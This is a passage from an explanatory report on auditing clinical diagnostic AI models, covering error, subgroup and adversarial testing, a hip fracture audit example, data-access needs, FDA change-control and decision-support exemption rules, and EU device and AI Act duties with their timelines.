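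After collecting the data, the model and earlier test results, the auditors carry out three kinds of test. In error analysis, clinicians look through the model's mistakes for a common feature. Subgroup testing measures accuracy in groups where the auditors expect trouble, based on the list of failures. These groups may be defined by an implant or a type of fracture as well as by age or sex. In adversarial testing, the auditors try to make the model fail with difficult but realistic inputs, such as a rotated or badly exposed X-ray.

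Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of audit in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection of proximal femoral fractures*. The model ranked patients very well, including at an outside hospital. But the audit found two problems that the AUC alone would not have revealed. The model made more errors in patients with abnormal bones, for instance from Paget's disease, and its balance of sensitivity and specificity shifted considerably at the outside hospital.

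The audit should end with a decision. The developer may retrain the model, or the hospital may change the threshold, exclude a group, add a human check or withdraw the model. According to *Beyond ideals*, a paper on fairness and transparency in medical AI, audit frameworks of this kind call for reporting the datasets, test results, plans for reducing risk, final decisions and any changes to the system after the audit. The hospital should also set a date for the next audit.

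None of this is possible without access to the right information:

| Who | What they need |
|---|---|
| Hospital monitoring team | Every score, with the threshold, model version, scanner and scanner software; later diagnoses; patients' age, sex and, where recorded, ethnicity |
| Auditor | A way to run the model on altered images; the sources of the training data and the disease rate at each; the network's internal values for some inspection methods |
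| Supplier | The cases the model got wrong, without patients' identities |
| Clinicians | Current local accuracy, known failures and a quick way to report an error |
| Regulator | Serious incidents and changes to the device |

A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should ask at that point for access to the model's scores, advance notice of updates and enough time to test each update before it goes live. The department that runs the scanners should also tell the monitoring team about every upgrade to them.

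### American rules on changes and explanations

A supplier in the United States can get permission in advance to change its model by including a plan for the changes in its application to market the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the agency authorizes the plan, the supplier can make those changes without a new application for each one. A plan might, for example, allow retraining on images from a new scanner if sensitivity stays above a stated level.

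This lets a supplier correct drift faster, but the model a hospital tested may change under the same authorisation. The hospital should ask to see the plan and repeat at least part of its local test after each update. The plan covers only the supplier's changes, so a hospital that fine-tunes the model itself can't rely on it.

FDA's advice on managing these devices over their whole life is less settled. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published as a draft in January 2025, covers design, development, deployment and maintenance, and recommends what suppliers should include in an application. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the second of its two priority lists. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that finishing the guidance had become a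 top priority for fiscal 2027. FDA guidance is not legally binding even when final, but American hospitals are legally required to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

Some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from device regulation altogether. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. Software has to meet all four criteria:

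1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

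The first criterion for exemption, as set out in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), excludes every network that reads X-rays, skin photographs or tissue slides, so adding a heatmap or a written rationale can't make such a network exempt.

The fourth criterion, quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, matters for models that use recorded findings. A short points score should meet it easily, since a doctor can check every term. The case is weaker for a network with a post-hoc explanation, because the explanation may not match what the network used. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. This is sensible, because a doctor with two minutes to decide may be unable to review even a readable rule.

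An exempt model can still be inaccurate. The exemption removes the agency's review, so the hospital's own test becomes more important.

Products built on general-purpose language models pose a further difficulty because the company that owns the underlying model may change it even if the device's supplier changes nothing. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the supplier's own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

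### European rules and their dates

In the European Union, a diagnostic model is a medical device under Regulation 2017/745. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must monitor the device on the market and report serious incidents. Anyone who modifies a device in a way that could affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a hospital should get legal advice before fine-tuning a purchased model.

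The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI in devices that need independent assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties. The postponed duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to systems on a separate list of sensitive uses (Annex III), such as recruitment, from 2 December 2027. The regulation also moved machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly, but kept medical devices in it.

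| AI Act duty | Who has it | When it applies to a diagnostic device |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Supplier and hospital | Already applies |
| Make the output interpretable and give instructions that cover accuracy and known risks (Article 13) | Supplier | 2 August 2028 |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and guard against over-reliance (Article 14) | Supplier | 2 August 2028 |
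| Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs (Article 26) | Hospital | 2 August 2028 |
| Explain an individual decision to the person affected (Article 86) | Hospital | Only if the system is also on the Annex III list |

Many models now in use will be exempt from these duties for longer. The Act will apply to a system on the market before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. New copies of an unchanged system are also exempt. However, suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. These systems may include those in public hospitals.

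Article 13 requires interpretable output, but it doesn't prescribe a heatmap or a readable model. Clear instructions, local accuracy figures and a well-tested display may meet this requirement better than a post-hoc explanation. Most patients will have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III. Those systems do include ones for triaging emergency patients. Data-protection law gives patients separate rights when a decision about them is fully automated.

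The amendment also helps hospitals check accuracy in different groups. In exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could affect health. The amendment doesn't require them to do this, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

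By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit overlapping duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14. It cannot limit the hospital's duties in Article 26 in this way. Guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed revising the medical device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws, so the duties for medical devices could change again before 2028.
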